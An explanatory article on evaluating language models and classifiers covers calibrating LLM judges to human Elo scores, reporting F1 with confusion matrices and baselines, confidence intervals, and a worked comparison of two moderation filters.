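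Kargi and Salinas had eight judges compare answers from 55 models on Arena prompts, and checked the resulting Elo scores against those from human votes. The judges mostly got the order right, with a Spearman's rho between 0.87 and 0.98. But their Elo scores were off by 46 points on average because they rated strong models too high and weak ones too low.

The researchers blame the way evaluators convert judgements into wins. Each judge graded both answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, and the answer with the higher average won, so an 8 to 2 win counted the same as a 9 to 8 win. Human voters agreed with the judge 85% of the time when the grades were more than 4 points apart, but only 53% of the time when they were nearly equal.

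Their correction replaces the win with a probability,

P(A wins) = σ(β × s),

where s is the difference in grades, σ is the logistic function and β is a constant that they fit to human votes on other models. For one judge, β was 0.60. An 8-to-2 result then counts as 0.97 of a win and a 9-to-8 result as 0.65. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these fractions cut the average error from 45.9 to 17.9 points and hardly changed the order of the models.

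Kargi and Salinas also used the errors on known models to calculate 90% intervals for new ones. The correction narrowed the typical interval from 132–261 points wide, depending on the judge, to 74–143. Even a 74-point interval is about ±37 points, so the method can place a new model roughly on the human scale but can't separate models ranked close together on a leaderboard. The intervals are also valid only if the new model and its prompts resemble the ones used for calibration. The Qwen judges failed in some cases when the researchers used other collections of votes.

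### The minimum report for F1 and similar scores

The most useful numbers to publish with an F1 score are the four counts in the confusion matrix. Readers can use them to calculate precision, recall, the share of positives, and F1 under any averaging method. If there are too many classes to print the full table, the report should give the size of each class, the averaging formula, and precision and recall for the classes that matter. Giving the formula is safer than giving only its name, because "macro F1" can refer to two different formulas.

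A trivial baseline shows how much of the score comes from the test set's class balance. If a share p of the items is positive, labeling every item positive gives an F1 of 2p / (1 + p). For accuracy, the baseline is to choose the largest class every time.

A human baseline shows how much room is left for improvement. The International Network recommends baselines such as human performance because they show whether a score of 10% is strong or poor, and adds that the baselines also need to be statistically sound. For a classifier, a second person can provide the baseline by labeling the same items without seeing the first person's labels. If the two sets of labels have an F1 of 0.89 against each other, a model that scores 0.95 against the first person's labels may just have learned that person's habits.

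If a program or an LLM grades the answers, the evaluator should also compare its grades with people's on a representative sample. The International Network calls this check one of the most important differences from human grading. It also warns that automating grading can push evaluators towards whatever a machine can score easily, instead of what they wanted to measure.

The interval around a score depends on which of two quantities is being estimated. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, separates benchmark accuracy, or performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, or performance on the larger population of similar questions. If a classifier always gives the same answer to the same post, its benchmark accuracy has no uncertainty, because running it again would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because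 the test contains only a sample of the posts the classifier could be given.

The usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST found that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer should normally ask for generalized accuracy, because the posts on the site won't be the ones in the test.

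Running each question several times narrows the intervals. So does a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates an ability for each LLM and a difficulty for each question, much as Epoch's index does for whole benchmarks. When NIST tried this method on 22 LLMs and three benchmarks, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages, but it required more assumptions about the data, some of which evaluators can check.

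The same analysis can show whether models' errors are consistent or vary between attempts. The models that NIST tested averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about small tables and a set about logical fallacies, but their answers to the fallacy questions were more likely to be right on one attempt and wrong on the next. A developer could reduce errors that vary by taking the majority answer from several attempts, but this would do less for consistent errors.

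### A report card for two filters

Suppose a website is choosing between two filters, Alder and Birch. Both are language models that read a post, decide whether it is harmful and write a sentence explaining why. Before testing them, the site decides that a filter must catch at least 80% of harmful posts and that at least 60% of the posts it flags must be harmful.

Moderators compare the filters in pairs, and the relative half of the card is:

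| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Pool | Six filters, tested in October 2026 |
| Judges | The site's moderators, who see the post, both verdicts and both explanations |
| Comparisons | 18,000 in total, 1,200 for each pair of filters |
| Ties | Count as half a win for each side |
| Method | Bradley–Terry, with intervals from resampling posts |
| Anchor | Last year's filter, at 1000 |
| Scores | Alder 1124 ± 7 (first), Birch 1100 ± 7 (second) |
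| Alder against Birch | 300 wins, 216 losses, 684 ties |

The absolute score comes from 2,000 posts drawn at random from the site, 200 of them harmful. A second moderator labels the same posts for comparison.

| | Alder | Birch | Second moderator | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful posts caught (of 200) | 150 | 176 | 180 | 200 |
| False alarms (of 1,800) | 50 | 84 | 24 | 1,800 |
| Precision | 0.750 | 0.677 | 0.882 | 0.100 |
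| Recall | 0.750 | 0.880 | 0.900 | 1.000 |
| F1 | 0.750 | 0.765 | 0.891 | 0.182 |

Only Birch meets both requirements. Its recall is plausibly between 83% and 92%, and its precision between 62% and 73%. Alder's recall is too low, though the top of its plausible range (69% to 80%) just reaches the threshold.

### When the two scores disagree

Alder has a higher Elo score than Birch but a lower F1 score. The site can look for the cause of the disagreement in four steps, starting with the one that takes the least work.

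Alder's 24-point Elo lead has an interval of about ± 7, so it is unlikely to be luck. The F1 scores need a paired test, because both filters labelled the same posts and some posts are hard for both. The site draws 2,000 posts at random from the test set, allowing repeats, then calculates both F1 scores on that draw and records the difference. After a few thousand draws, the middle 95% of the differences run from about −0.03 to +0.07. Treating the scores as if from separate tests would widen the interval from ± 0.05 to ± 0.064. Both intervals include zero, so Birch's F1 lead of 0.015 could be luck.

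The difference in recall is too large to put down to chance. Both filters caught the same 138 harmful posts and both missed another 12, but Birch alone caught 38 and Alder alone caught 12. If the filters were equally good at finding harmful posts, a split at least this uneven would happen about three times in 10,000. On the harmless posts, Birch alone raised 52 false alarms and Alder alone raised 18, so Alder's advantage there is also real. The F1 scores are close because these two differences nearly cancel out.

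A report should check whether ties and margins change the result. Alder leads Birch in their direct matches by 24 points if the site counts ties and by 57 if it drops them. The F1 difference would count as a draw under TextClass Benchmark's 0.05 margin. Neither the handling of ties nor the margin explains why moderators prefer the filter that misses more harmful posts.

**Checking the pool.** Alder's score in its direct matches with Birch is (300 + 342) / 1,200, or 53.5%, which converts to the same 24-point lead as in the full fit, so the other four filters aren't distorting the gap. If the two figures had differed by much more than the noise, the site would have to look for a cycle or near-copies in the pool. The site can also check at this point that both tests used the same versions and settings, since a mismatch of this kind was the problem with Llama 4 Maverick.

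It helps to check whether both scores measure the same thing. In the labelled test, exactly one of the two filters was right on 120 of the 2,000 posts, or 6%. At that rate, moderators making 1,200 comparisons on similar posts should see about 72 such cases, but they picked a winner 516 times. Most of their choices must therefore depend on something other than the verdict.

Sorting the votes by whether the verdicts were right confirms it:

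| Posts | Alder preferred | Birch preferred | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one verdict right | 38 | 34 | 0 |
| Both right or both wrong | 262 | 182 | 684 |

Nearly all of Alder's lead comes from posts on which both filters gave the same verdict, so the moderators could only be comparing the explanations. Alder's Elo score is therefore good evidence that its explanations are better, but poor evidence about which filter finds more harmful posts. The site's requirements are about finding harmful posts, so the site should choose Birch. Birch catches almost as many as the second moderator but raises more than three times as many false alarms, so someone should still review the posts it flags.

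The choice depends on the mix of posts staying the same. If the share of harmful posts fell to 1% and the error rates didn't change, only about 16% of Birch's flags and 21% of Alder's would be correct, and neither filter would meet the site's requirements.
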